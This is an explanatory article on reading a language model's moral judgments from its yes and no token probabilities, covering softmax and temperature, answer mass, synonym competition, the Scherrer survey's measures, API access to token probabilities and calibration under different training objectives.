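# Reading a language model's moral judgment from its yes and no probabilities, and how few-shot prompts change the reading

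## Next-token probabilities, few-shot prompts and moral questions

A large language model, such as GPT, Claude or Llama, takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It produces a reply one token at a time, recomputing the probabilities after each. Researchers who study how these models handle moral questions often look at the probabilities rather than the finished reply. For example, given the question "Is it wrong to read a friend's diary? Answer yes or no.", the model assigns some probability to "Yes", some to "No", and the rest to the other tokens in its vocabulary before it produces a reply. The yes-probability is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", which gives a number between 0 and 1.

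The common practice of treating that number as the model's moral opinion, or as its degree of confidence in that opinion, raises three questions. How does a researcher obtain the number, and what choices go into it? How does it change when the prompt contains a few worked examples before the question? And is it a calibrated moral opinion, so that 0.7 means something as definite as a good weather forecaster's 70%?

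### Tokens, scores and the softmax

Each item in the vocabulary is a token, which is a word or a piece of a word, often with the preceding space attached. Most English tokens correspond roughly to words, but other languages are split more finely. In the draft textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show the German title of a paper by Einstein, in which twelve words make 27 tokens. Capital letters and spaces can also distinguish tokens, so "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front can be three separate entries, each with its own probability.

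The network inside the model does not compute probabilities directly. For each token it computes a raw score, which practitioners call a logit and which can be any real number, negative ones included. A step called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and divides each value by the total, which makes them add up to one. A setting called the temperature, T, usually enters as well. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

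pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the vocabulary has four tokens and that the diary question gives "Yes" a score of 2, "No" a score of 1, "It" (as in "It depends") a score of 0 and "Reading" a score of −1. At a temperature of 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37. They add up to about 11.48, so "Yes" has a probability of 7.39 / 11.48, or 0.644. The same scores at other temperatures come out quite differently:

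| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 2 | 0.865 | 0.644 | 0.455 |
| "No" | 1 | 0.117 | 0.237 | 0.276 |
| "It" | 0 | 0.016 | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| "Reading" | −1 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.102 |

*The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on chance in the behaviour of AI agents, points out that the softmax denominator includes every score in the vocabulary. The probability of "Yes" can therefore fall when the score of "It" rises, even if the score of "Yes" stays the same. Changes in the scores of "It" or "Reading" don't affect the ratio of the "Yes" probability to the "No" probability, which equals exp((2 − 1) / T), or about 2.7 at a temperature of 1.

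Temperature changes the probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between them and raises the leading token's probability, while dividing by one above 1 narrows the gaps and moves the probabilities towards equality. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with four candidate words after "So long and thanks for". With the same network scores throughout, the leading candidate, "all", has a probability of 0.44 at a temperature of 1 and 0.95 at 0.1, while at 100 all four words have a probability of 0.25. A report that a model "gives 0.87 to yes" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the temperature.

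### Reading a probability and sampling an answer

To produce text, a program has to pick one token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in the example above it would print "Yes" every time. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so it would print "Yes" in about 64 runs out of 100 and "No" in about 24. Sampling is the usual method for large models because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, greedy decoding tends to produce generic and repetitive text. Someone who asks the diary question once and gets "No" has therefore learned little, because sampling would give that answer almost one time in four even though "Yes" is much more probable.

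A researcher who can see a model's token probabilities can read the exact probability of "Yes" from one pass through the network, without sampling replies. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 28 models, but many of the commercial interfaces, including those for GPT-4 and Claude, did not reveal these probabilities. The survey instead estimated them by asking the same question repeatedly at a temperature of 1 and counting the replies. It collected ten replies to each wording of a question for hard dilemmas and five for easy cases.

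Those are small samples. If the true probability is 0.5, an estimate from ten replies has a standard error of about 0.16, and five replies can give only six possible values (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on). Averaging over six wordings of each question, as Scherrer and colleagues did, reduces the noise. Sampling also has an advantage, which is that it can handle full-sentence answers. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024), a plain-language account of the same survey, explains that "I would choose option A" and "A" counted as the same answer. Someone who looked only at the first token would see "I" in the first reply and "A" in the second.

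Some studies use both methods. In *MoCa*, which compares models with human participants, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) normalised the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" where they could, and asked chat models to write out a label where they could not. They warn readers not to compare results between the two groups of models. This is sensible because a probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1, while a single written label records only which answer the model gave.

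### Base models and post-trained models

The probabilities depend heavily on how far a developer has taken the model's training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model has no special tendency to answer questions, and gives an answer only where one is the likely continuation. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a GPT model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, produced another request, about the theory of gravity. A base model could likewise continue the diary question with a second quiz question or the next line of a novel. This is one reason researchers often end a prompt with a cue such as "Answer:", which makes "Yes" and "No" far more natural continuations.

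Developers then usually train the model further to produce a post-trained model. In instruction tuning, the model learns from a large collection of instructions and suitable responses, some of which are refusals of illegal or immoral requests. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. Many current models also go through reinforcement learning (training by reward) on mathematical and similar problems whose answers a program can check.

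The preference stage makes a model's probabilities particularly hard to interpret for moral questions. In one example from Jurafsky and Martin, a parent asks the assistant to pose as them in a chat with their daughter while they are out at the cinema. The preferred response declines because this would be dishonest. Training on such pairs directly changes the probabilities of words in moral contexts, so a post-trained model's 0.644 for "Yes" reflects some mixture of what was common in its training text and what the raters liked, in proportions that can't be determined from the number alone.

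### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts

The prompt is the text that a user gives the model. In a chat product, the provider normally puts a "system prompt" before it, with general instructions on role and tone that may run to thousands of tokens. Every probability is conditional on all of this text, so a model has no single probability of "Yes" for the diary question that holds across contexts.

A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, perhaps with an instruction. A few-shot prompt first shows some questions with their answers filled in, called demonstrations. These terms became standard with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper compared prompts with no demonstrations, exactly one ("one-shot"), and as many as would fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. At the time, that was typically between 10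 and 100 demonstrations. The paper also cautions that "zero-shot" is ambiguous, because other researchers had used it for any method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged, even one that supplies demonstrations.

A two-shot version of the diary question might first ask whether it is wrong to keep a borrowed book, with the answer "Yes", and then ask whether it is wrong to take the last free seat on a bus, with the answer "No". The diary question would come third, with its answer left blank. The examples make the task and the form of the answer clear, which can help a great deal with a base model. But they also add one "Yes" and one "No" to the prompt, in that order, along with somebody's moral judgments about borrowed books and bus seats. Any of these could affect the scores for "Yes" and "No" on the diary question.

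Few-shot examples change the context and the internal activity it produces, but not the network's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. Researchers call this effect in-context learning. It lasts only while the examples are in the context, so, as Jurafsky and Martin note, whatever a model picks up this way is gone when the conversation ends. The same model can therefore give a zero-shot figure of 0.64 and a few-shot figure of 0.80, and neither is obviously the real one.

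### Calibration

Weather forecasting gives the simplest picture of what it would take for a probability to be trustworthy. Imagine a forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different mornings. If it rains on about seventy of those days, her 70% forecasts are well calibrated. If it rains on only fifty, she is overconfident. In general, forecasts are calibrated when, for every value p,

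P(event happens | forecast is p) = p

One day's weather can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, about 30 of those days should be dry. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so one checks it by sorting the forecasts into bands, such as 65% to 75%, and comparing the average forecast in each band with how often it rained.

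Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a probability is informative. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Applying calibration to ethics raises a more basic difficulty. Everyone can agree afterwards on whether it rained, but for the diary question someone first has to decide what to compare the probability with, such as the verdict of a panel of annotators or the share of people who answer "yes". In practice, the choice of test material largely determines this.

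### The moral questions that researchers use

The largest collections consist of labeled everyday acts. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced one called ETHICS, with more than 130,000 examples on justice, virtue, duty, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a narrator describes something they did, and the task is to predict whether the narrator clearly should not have done it. Paid online workers wrote about 10,000 scenarios of one or two sentences. Another 11,000 longer ones came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the narrator was in the wrong.

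Hendrycks and colleagues kept hard cases out of the main dataset. They had other workers label the short scenarios a second time and discarded those with low agreement. They included a Reddit story only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. The instructions excluded divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. The workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Each act therefore has one verdict, and "right" and "wrong" in the dataset mean what a large majority of such people would say without much hesitation. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) assembled a larger set of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments to train a moral-judgment system called Delphi. The situations include pairs in which a few words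 change the judgment, such as "helping a friend" and "helping a friend spread fake news".

The survey by Scherrer and colleagues has 680 dilemmas, scenarios in which neither of two possible actions is clearly better. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. Another 687 scenarios have an obvious answer, such as one in which a driver must decide whether to slow down for a pedestrian. GPT-4 drafted these easy scenarios and was later one of the 28 models tested, which is not ideal, though human annotators checked that one action was preferable. The dilemmas have no correct label, so a researcher can measure how firmly and consistently a model favours one action but cannot score its choice as right or wrong.

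Vignettes from psychology lie somewhere between the two. Nie and colleagues took 62 moral stories from four published papers. The original researchers had written the stories to vary whether a death is the means to an end or a side effect, whether the protagonist uses physical force, whether the victim would have died anyway, and who benefits. Nie and colleagues then collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story. The outcome for a story is the proportion who answered "yes", so an even split is a valid outcome of 0.5. For 29 of the 62 stories, the proportion was roughly between 0.4 and 0.6. With only 25 answers per story, the standard error near an even split is about 0.1, so some of those stories may be less contested than they look. Nie and colleagues asked whether the act was morally permissible, so a "yes" expresses approval, whereas a "yes" to the question about the diary expresses condemnation.

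## How the yes-probability is computed

A researcher first fixes the exact text of the prompt, including spaces, and notes whether "yes" means the act is wrong or acceptable. Running the model once on this prompt then gives the probability of each possible next token.

Next, the researcher picks out the tokens that express each answer and adds up their probabilities. For "yes" these are usually "Yes" and "yes", with and without a leading space, and the forms of "no" follow the same pattern. Most software reports the natural logarithm of each probability, so a reported −1.61 stands for 0.20, and the conversion has to come before the addition. If Y is the total for the forms of "yes" and N is the total for the forms of "no", then

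yes-probability = Y / (Y + N)

answer mass = Y + N

log-odds = ln(Y / N)

The answer mass is the total next-token probability that the model assigns to the two answers, "yes" and "no". The log-odds are zero when the two are equally likely, positive when "yes" is more likely, and negative when "no" is more likely.

Suppose the diary question produces these probabilities:

| Form | "yes" | "no" |
|---|---|---|
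| Capitalised, no space | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Capitalised, leading space | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Lower case, no space | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Lower case, leading space | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The other 0.28 falls on tokens such as "It" and "I". The yes-probability is 0.48 / 0.72, or 0.67, the answer mass is 0.72, and the log-odds are ln 2, or 0.69. A researcher who counts fewer forms gets different figures from the same output:

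| Forms counted | Yes-probability | Answer mass | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Capitalised only | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Capitalised, no space | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Lower case only | 0.82 | 0.22 | 1.50 |

Two people could report 0.67 and 0.56 for the same model and prompt without either making an arithmetic mistake. The end of the prompt also affects the result. After "Answer:", the continuation usually begins with a space, whereas a chat model's reply starts on a new line and usually doesn't. A program that counts only "Yes" without a space can miss most of the probability on "yes".

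Log-odds contain the same information as the yes-probability but are easier to compare near the extremes. Moving from 0.50 to 0.67 roughly doubles the odds of "yes", and so does moving from 0.98 to 0.99, although the second change in probability is much smaller. Both add about 0.7 to the log-odds. When each answer has only one form, the log-odds also equal the raw score of "Yes" minus the raw score of "No", divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a prompt change that adds 1 to the score of "Yes" and leaves the score of "No" unchanged therefore adds 1 to the log-odds, whatever the starting point.

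Forecasters had already tried this method on GPT-3 by early 2023. For example, they asked whether Vladimir Putin would be President of Russia at the end of the year and added "[Yes/No]" to the question. They then compared the probabilities of "Yes", "yes", "No" and "no" directly instead of running the query a hundred times. Another option was to compare the probabilities of two opposite sentences, "Putin will be the president" and "Putin will not be the president", but the negative sentence has an extra word, which tends to make it less probable whatever the facts are.

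The first token can also be misleading. A reply that starts with "No" may be "No doubt it is wrong", which means "yes" to the diary question. Telling the model to answer in one word makes this less likely, but the only way to find out how often it happens is to read the complete replies.

### What the answer mass adds

After dividing by Y + N, we can no longer tell how large Y + N was. If the forms of "yes" total 0.02 and the forms of "no" total 0.01, the yes-probability is again 0.67 and the log-odds are again 0.69, but 97% of the probability is on other tokens. Most sampled replies would begin with something like "It depends", and the 0.67 would describe only about three replies in a hundred. Small probabilities are also less reliable. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) note in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that language models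 are generally poorly calibrated on improbable tokens.

Assigning all the missing probability to "no", and then to "yes", gives the lowest and highest possible share of "yes". In the worked example, the share would be 0.48 if all of the remaining 0.28 belonged to replies that amount to "no", and 0.76 if it all belonged to replies that amount to "yes". With the 3% answer mass, the limits are 0.02 and 0.99, which rule out almost nothing. The distance between the limits is always one minus the answer mass.

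Wiegreffe and colleagues use similar reasoning to test whether synonyms could change a multiple-choice answer. The answer is safe if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. In one of their examples, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, so the remaining 0.10 could not close the gap of 0.20. The diary example narrowly fails this test. Its two answers have a combined probability of 0.72, and the remaining 0.28 is larger than the gap of 0.24 between them, so it could change which answer is ahead.

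The answer mass depends heavily on the prompt's format. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on multiple-choice questions about elementary science, common sense and exam subjects. On the exam questions, showing a model the answer options without the question raised the average answer mass from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised accuracy by about 12 points but answer mass by only about 3. One demonstration that included the answer options also greatly raised the answer mass of models that had a low answer mass without one.

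A high answer mass is thus mainly a sign that the model is following the format, and it did not reliably go with better answers. Accuracy tended to fall as the answer mass rose for GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which were trained only to predict text, but the two rose together for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which had further training. These are old models and the questions had correct answers, so the pattern may not carry over to moral questions put to current models. In both settings, though, a low answer mass is a good reason to distrust a yes-probability, while a high one is little evidence that the judgment is good.

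### Synonyms that split an answer

Capital letters are a mild case of a wider problem that *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) identified. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so different ways of expressing the same answer compete with each other. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". But when Holtzman and colleagues changed only the wording of the correct option, from "USA" to the rarer "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability.

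This is a serious concern for questions with open answers because moral vocabulary is full of synonyms. Suppose a model completes the sentence "Reading a friend's diary is" with "fine" at a probability of 0.25, "wrong" at 0.20, "immoral" at 0.08, "unethical" at 0.07 and "bad" at 0.05. If we compare only "wrong" and "fine", "wrong" has a 0.44 share of their combined probability. Adding the other three words to "wrong" raises the share for condemnation to 0.62 and reverses the result. But "bad" and "immoral" arguably don't mean quite the same thing, and there is no complete list of words to add. Yes-or-no questions reduce the problem because they have few natural answers, though "Absolutely" and "Not really" still take some of the probability.

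Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that avoids the need for a list of synonyms. It divides the probability of each answer after the question by its probability after a short generic prompt:

score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | generic prompt)

The score measures how much the question raises the probability of that answer, so a rare phrase is not penalized just for being rare. The correction can change whether "yes" or "no" comes out ahead. If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" has 0.10 after the bare cue "Answer:", the scores in the worked example are 0.48 / 0.30 = 1.6 for "yes" and 0.24 / 0.10 = 2.4 for "no". "No" now leads, although "yes" was twice as probable before the correction. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the model's general lean towards "yes" is a bias to remove, and on whether "Answer:" measures that lean well.

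There is little evidence that the correction helps on yes-or-no questions. On OpenBookQA, which has science questions with varied answers, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0%. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, it lowered accuracy for two sizes of GPT-3, left it unchanged for one, and raised it from 62.5% to 64.0% for the largest. None of these models did much better than the 62.2% they would score by giving every BoolQ question the same answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that the correction helped whenever the prompt omitted the answer options, but generally hurt the two strongest models they tested. For a post-trained model and a prompt that asks for "yes" or "no", it therefore seems better to merge the forms and report the answer mass.

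### Scherrer and colleagues' measures

The survey by Scherrer and colleagues replaces the list of tokens with a definition that covers every possible reply. Each scenario x offers two actions. The action likelihood of action a is the total probability of all replies that express a choice of a:

p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every reply s in c(a)

Here c(a) is the set of replies with that meaning. The probability of a longer reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. "No doubt it is wrong" counts towards condemnation under this definition, despite its first word. The yes-probability is an approximation that takes less computation, because it uses only the probabilities of the first token and rescales the result.

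Scherrer and colleagues then apply the same idea to the question. A model's answer may depend on the wording, so they average the action likelihood over a set of question forms Z:

p(a | Z(x)) = Σ p(a | z(x)) p(z), summed over every form z in Z

They call this the marginal action likelihood. The weight p(z) is the probability of asking the question in form z. This probability is unknown, and they acknowledge that different weights can change the conclusions. They gave equal weight to six forms, made from three layouts with the two actions in either order. One layout labels the actions A and B, another asks the model to repeat the action it would take, and the third asks it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it prefers the first action to the second. Reversing the actions in the yes-or-no layout also reverses what "yes" means, so a model that always answered "yes" would score exactly 0.5 in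 that layout, correctly showing no preference.

An average of 0.5 can still mean very different things, and entropy helps to separate them. The entropy of a set of action likelihoods is

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

With two actions it is 1 bit for an even split, 0 when one action is certain, and about 0.72 for a split of 80 to 20. Scherrer and colleagues compute it for each question form and take the average, which they call QF-E. A separate measure, question-form consistency or QF-C, compares the answer to each form with the overall average:

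QF-C = 1 − (1/|Z|) Σ KL(p_z ‖ p̄)

|Z| is the number of forms, p_z is the pair of action likelihoods under form z, and p̄ is their average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. With equal weights, the entropy of the average equals QF-E plus (1 − QF-C). Total uncertainty thus splits exactly into uncertainty within each wording and disagreement between wordings. Four invented models show the difference:

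| Likelihood of the first action | Average | Entropy of average | QF-E | QF-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in all six forms | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 in three forms, 0 in three | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 in three forms, 0.1 in three | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 in all six forms | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The model in the second row might just be choosing whichever action comes first. Its average equals that of the model in the first row, which favors neither action under any wording, so the average alone would make the two look equally undecided. Someone who used only one wording would get 1 or 0 from the model in the second row and might report a firm moral conviction.

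### What the survey found in 2023

Scherrer and colleagues ran the survey in May and June 2023 on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, the smallest of which had 80 million parameters. All of them had some training beyond next-token prediction, so the results don't cover base models. The scenarios follow ten rules of common morality from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". Three annotators voted on whether each easy scenario was clear enough to keep. The researchers wrote 100 ambiguous scenarios by hand, used text-davinci-003 to generate about 2,000 more, and kept those that passed a manual review.

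Most models favoured the commonsense action in the clear cases. The exceptions were mainly small models, which failed in two ways that the measures could distinguish. Three small OpenAI models gave confident answers that changed with the layout or the order of the actions. Small models from Google and the BigScience project gave consistent answers, but with low confidence under every wording. Some larger models also made occasional, unexpected errors. In one scenario, a card player could deal himself better cards from the bottom of the deck, and at least seven of the 28 models gave that action a marginal likelihood of 75% or more.

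Most models were close to undecided on the dilemmas, but several of the larger ones had clearer preferences. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 were in a group with an average entropy of about 0.7, equivalent to a split of roughly 80 to 20. GPT-4, the two Claude models and PaLM 2 also tended to favour the same actions, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. All four favoured refusing to help the terminally ill mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that training on human preferences caused the agreement, but they did not test this by comparing the same model before and after such training. Every model in the survey is now more than three years old.

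Most models were more uncertain in the yes-or-no layout than in the other two. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contained fewer questions of that type. If so, some of the uncertainty in a yes-probability comes from the question's format rather than the dilemma.

### Estimating the figure from sampled replies

Action likelihood is a sum over too many replies to compute directly, so Scherrer and colleagues estimated it from samples, even for models with open weights. They used matching rules to sort the replies by meaning, and sampled at temperature 1 to avoid exaggerating the most likely answer. Greedy decoding would make QF-E zero, and all the remaining uncertainty would look like inconsistency between wordings.

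For an estimated probability p based on n independent replies, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the yes-probability, n is the number of replies that amount to "yes" or "no". Suppose that of 100 replies to the diary question, 48 amount to "yes", 24 to "no" and 28 to neither. The estimate is 48 / 72, or 0.67, with a standard error of √(0.67 × 0.33 / 72), or about 0.056. A 95% interval runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.78. If the answer mass were 3%, 100 replies would contain about three answers, and the standard error would be around 0.27.

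Halving the standard error takes four times as many replies, and a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,500 usable replies per question when the split is near even. If every reply is the same, the formula gives a standard error of zero and the estimated log-odds are infinite. Yet a model with a 26% chance of "no" will still produce ten "yes" replies in a row about one time in twenty.

Scherrer and colleagues collected 60 replies to each dilemma and 30 to each clear case across all six forms, so the standard errors of their averages are at most about 0.065 and 0.09. These errors are small enough for comparing models across hundreds of scenarios but rather large for judging a single one. If a model's true likelihood of choosing an action is 0.70 under every wording, its estimated likelihood will still reach their 75% threshold for a strong preference about one time in four.

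Small samples also bias the entropy measures downward. If a model is evenly split under every wording, its true QF-E and QF-C are both 1. With five replies per form, the expected estimate of QF-E is only about 0.83, because five replies can't divide evenly. The expected estimate of QF-C is about 0.86, because chance differences between the forms are counted as inconsistency. Undecided models therefore seem slightly more decided and slightly less consistent than they are.

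Scherrer and colleagues' treatment of refusals is more questionable. They excluded replies that chose neither action, much as the yes-probability excludes other tokens. If a model gave no valid reply to one form of a question, they entered a likelihood of 0.5, which makes a model that always refuses look the same as one that is evenly divided. Such replies were rare for most models, partly because the prompts included an instruction not to use openings such as "As an AI language model". But a refusal to answer a question about assisted suicide is arguably a response worth recording, so the share of valid replies should be reported with the estimate, as the answer mass should be for the same reason.

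### Which models reveal their token probabilities

Anyone who can download a model's weights can run it and read the whole next-token distribution. Companies that offer a model only through an online interface decide how much of the distribution to reveal. According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion*, developers can request up to 20 of the most probable tokens at each position, but the interface sometimes returns fewer. Support also varies by model.

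The twenty most probable tokens are usually enough to estimate the yes-probability, even if some forms of "yes" or "no" are missing from the list, because a missing token can be no more probable than the last one listed. Suppose the forms of "yes" total 0.95, none of the four forms of "no" appears, and the twentieth token has a probability of 0.0001. The forms of "no" then total at most 0.0004, so the yes-probability is at least 0.9995. The log-odds are at least about 7.8 but have no upper limit, so it may be impossible to compare the log-odds of two very confident answers.

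Reasoning models, which generate reasoning before they answer, are a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so they can't return token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. The guide does not cover the newer versions of Astra and Sol that OpenAI has since announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

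A researcher can still ask GPT-6 Astra the diary question many times and count the answers, but the same restriction prevents them from choosing the temperature. The model also reasons before it answers, and its reasoning differs from run to run, so the count doesn't measure the probability of "yes" straight after the question.

Turning reasoning off has not always been enough to get probabilities for several tokens. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five top tokens, while requests for two or more from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 caused a server error. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini. Even a single top token can put a bound on the yes-probability. If that token is "Yes" with a probability of 0.9, the forms of "no" can't total more than 0.1, so the yes-probability is at least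 0.9.

Google offers a similar feature for Gemini through Vertex AI, its cloud service, and *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to request between 1 and 20 alternatives for each token. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer reported on Google's forum that these two models returned no token probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Because this is only one user's report, a researcher planning a study should first send a test request to the exact model.

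## What the yes-probability could mean

Suppose a model is asked whether an act is wrong, and its probability of answering "yes" is 0.7. The number could be a text frequency, meaning that 70% of passages like the prompt continue with "yes". It could be a forecast that 70% of people surveyed would say "yes". It could be a degree of belief, meaning that the model is in some sense 70% sure the act is wrong. Or it could be a choice rate, meaning that the model would answer "yes" 70% of the time.

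All four can differ for a single question, such as "Is it wrong to tell children that Santa Claus is real?" The figures here are invented. People who object to the story write about it more often than parents who see no harm in it, so suppose that the answer is "yes" in 70% of the passages that ask and answer this question. In a survey, only 20% of adults might agree. Suppose also that the network contains an internal estimate of how likely the act is to be wrong, that this estimate is 0.4, and that it guides the network's advice to parents. Finally, suppose the program uses greedy decoding, so it always prints the more probable answer.

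| Reading | Value | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Text frequency | 0.7 | Count continuations in the training text |
| Survey forecast | 0.2 | Ask a sample of people |
| Degree of belief | 0.4 | Find the internal estimate and test whether it affects behaviour |
| Choice rate | 1.0 | Run the model as its users do and count the answers |

A yes-probability of 0.7 would be correct here only as a text frequency. The choice rate equals the yes-probability by definition only when the program samples at a temperature of 1, the reply is a single word, and we count only "yes" and "no". If the temperature is different or the model reasons before answering, the two need not be equal.

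In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) draw similar distinctions using a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Language models tend to favour the word "heads" even for a fair coin, so a model that is continuing a sentence about the toss may give "heads" a probability above 60%. Someone guessing the next toss should say "heads" every time, because that gives the most correct guesses, while someone stating the probability of heads should say 60%. Wagner and Abend also point out that writers tend to mention what is unusual. For example, models associate bananas with green, presumably because few people write that a banana is yellow. Moral writing probably has the same slant, since people have little reason to discuss an act that everyone finds harmless.

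### Why training on text favours the text frequency

During pretraining, the model receives a penalty for each token, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty is the log loss. Suppose a certain context continues with "yes" a fraction q of the time and with "no" the rest of the time, and the model gives "yes" a probability of p. The average loss is

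L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its derivative is

dL/dp = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p))

The denominator is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as p rises towards q and grows once p passes it. The minimum is therefore at p = q. If q is 0.7, the average loss is 0.611 at p = 0.7, 0.693 at 0.5, 0.765 at 0.9 and 1.389 at 0.99. Overstating the probability raises the average loss sharply because the 30% of passages that continue with "no" then carry a very large penalty.

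The same result holds for a whole vocabulary. If every token's probability matches its frequency, the yes-probability matches the frequency of "yes" among passages that continue with either answer. This is a good reason to read a base model's yes-probability as a text frequency rather than in one of the other ways. The formula has no term for whether an act is wrong, or for what people who don't write would say.

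The derivation describes an ideal model, which real models only approximate. Most questions in a moral survey don't occur in the training text, so there is often no count to match and the model has to generalise from similar passages.

The prompt determines which passages count as similar. Wagner and Abend compare the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" with a prompt that quotes the fragment and asks which word is most likely to follow. The probability of "are" after the fragment alone should match how often writers use it there. After the question, it should be close to 1 if "are" is the most common next word, because that is the correct answer. A base model's yes-probability for a moral question followed by "Answer:" likewise estimates how people respond in that format. Answer keys and advice columns may well be more one-sided than ordinary conversation about the same act.

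### What reward-based training changes

Instruction tuning usually keeps the log loss but trains the model on responses that a developer has selected or commissioned. The derivation therefore still applies, with q as the frequency of "yes" among those responses. If their writers followed company guidelines on moral questions, the yes-probability moves towards answers that fit the guidelines.

Training by reward changes the mathematics. If a "yes" earns a reward of r₁ and a "no" earns r₀, the average reward is

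R(p) = p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀

The expected approval rate is linear in p, the probability of "yes", so it is highest when p is 0 or 1. Suppose 70% of raters approve of "yes" and the other 30% approve of "no". A model that says "yes" 70% of the time gets approval in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, while one that always says "yes" gets it in 70%. Training on reward alone therefore pushes the probability of "yes" to 1, which no longer reflects the disagreement among raters.

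In practice, as Wagner and Abend note, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that model, and p₀ is the probability that the earlier model gave to "yes", setting the derivative to zero gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + (r₁ − r₀) / β

The optimal log-odds of yes are the old log-odds plus the difference in reward between yes and no, divided by β. With p₀ = 0.7 and rewards of 0.7 for yes and 0.3 for no, the new yes-probability is 0.78 if β is 1 and 0.99 if β is 0.1. The two cases have the same raters and base model and differ only in β, which is a training setting. Real training covers many prompts at once and stops before it reaches this optimum, so the formula can't predict the yes-probability of an actual product. But it shows why a yes-probability of 0.99 from a post-trained model need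 not mean that the training text or the raters were nearly unanimous, or that the model is nearly certain.

### Calibration on factual questions

Researchers can test this theory on factual questions because they can check the answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) reported that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. A model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly overconfident, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on exam questions, and post-training weakened the match considerably.

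The temperature correction suggests that post-training had made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. With two possible answers, a temperature of 2.5 divides the log-odds by 2.5, which turns 0.99 into 0.86 and leaves the ranking of questions unchanged. However, the temperature has to be fitted on questions with known answers, and contested moral questions don't have them.

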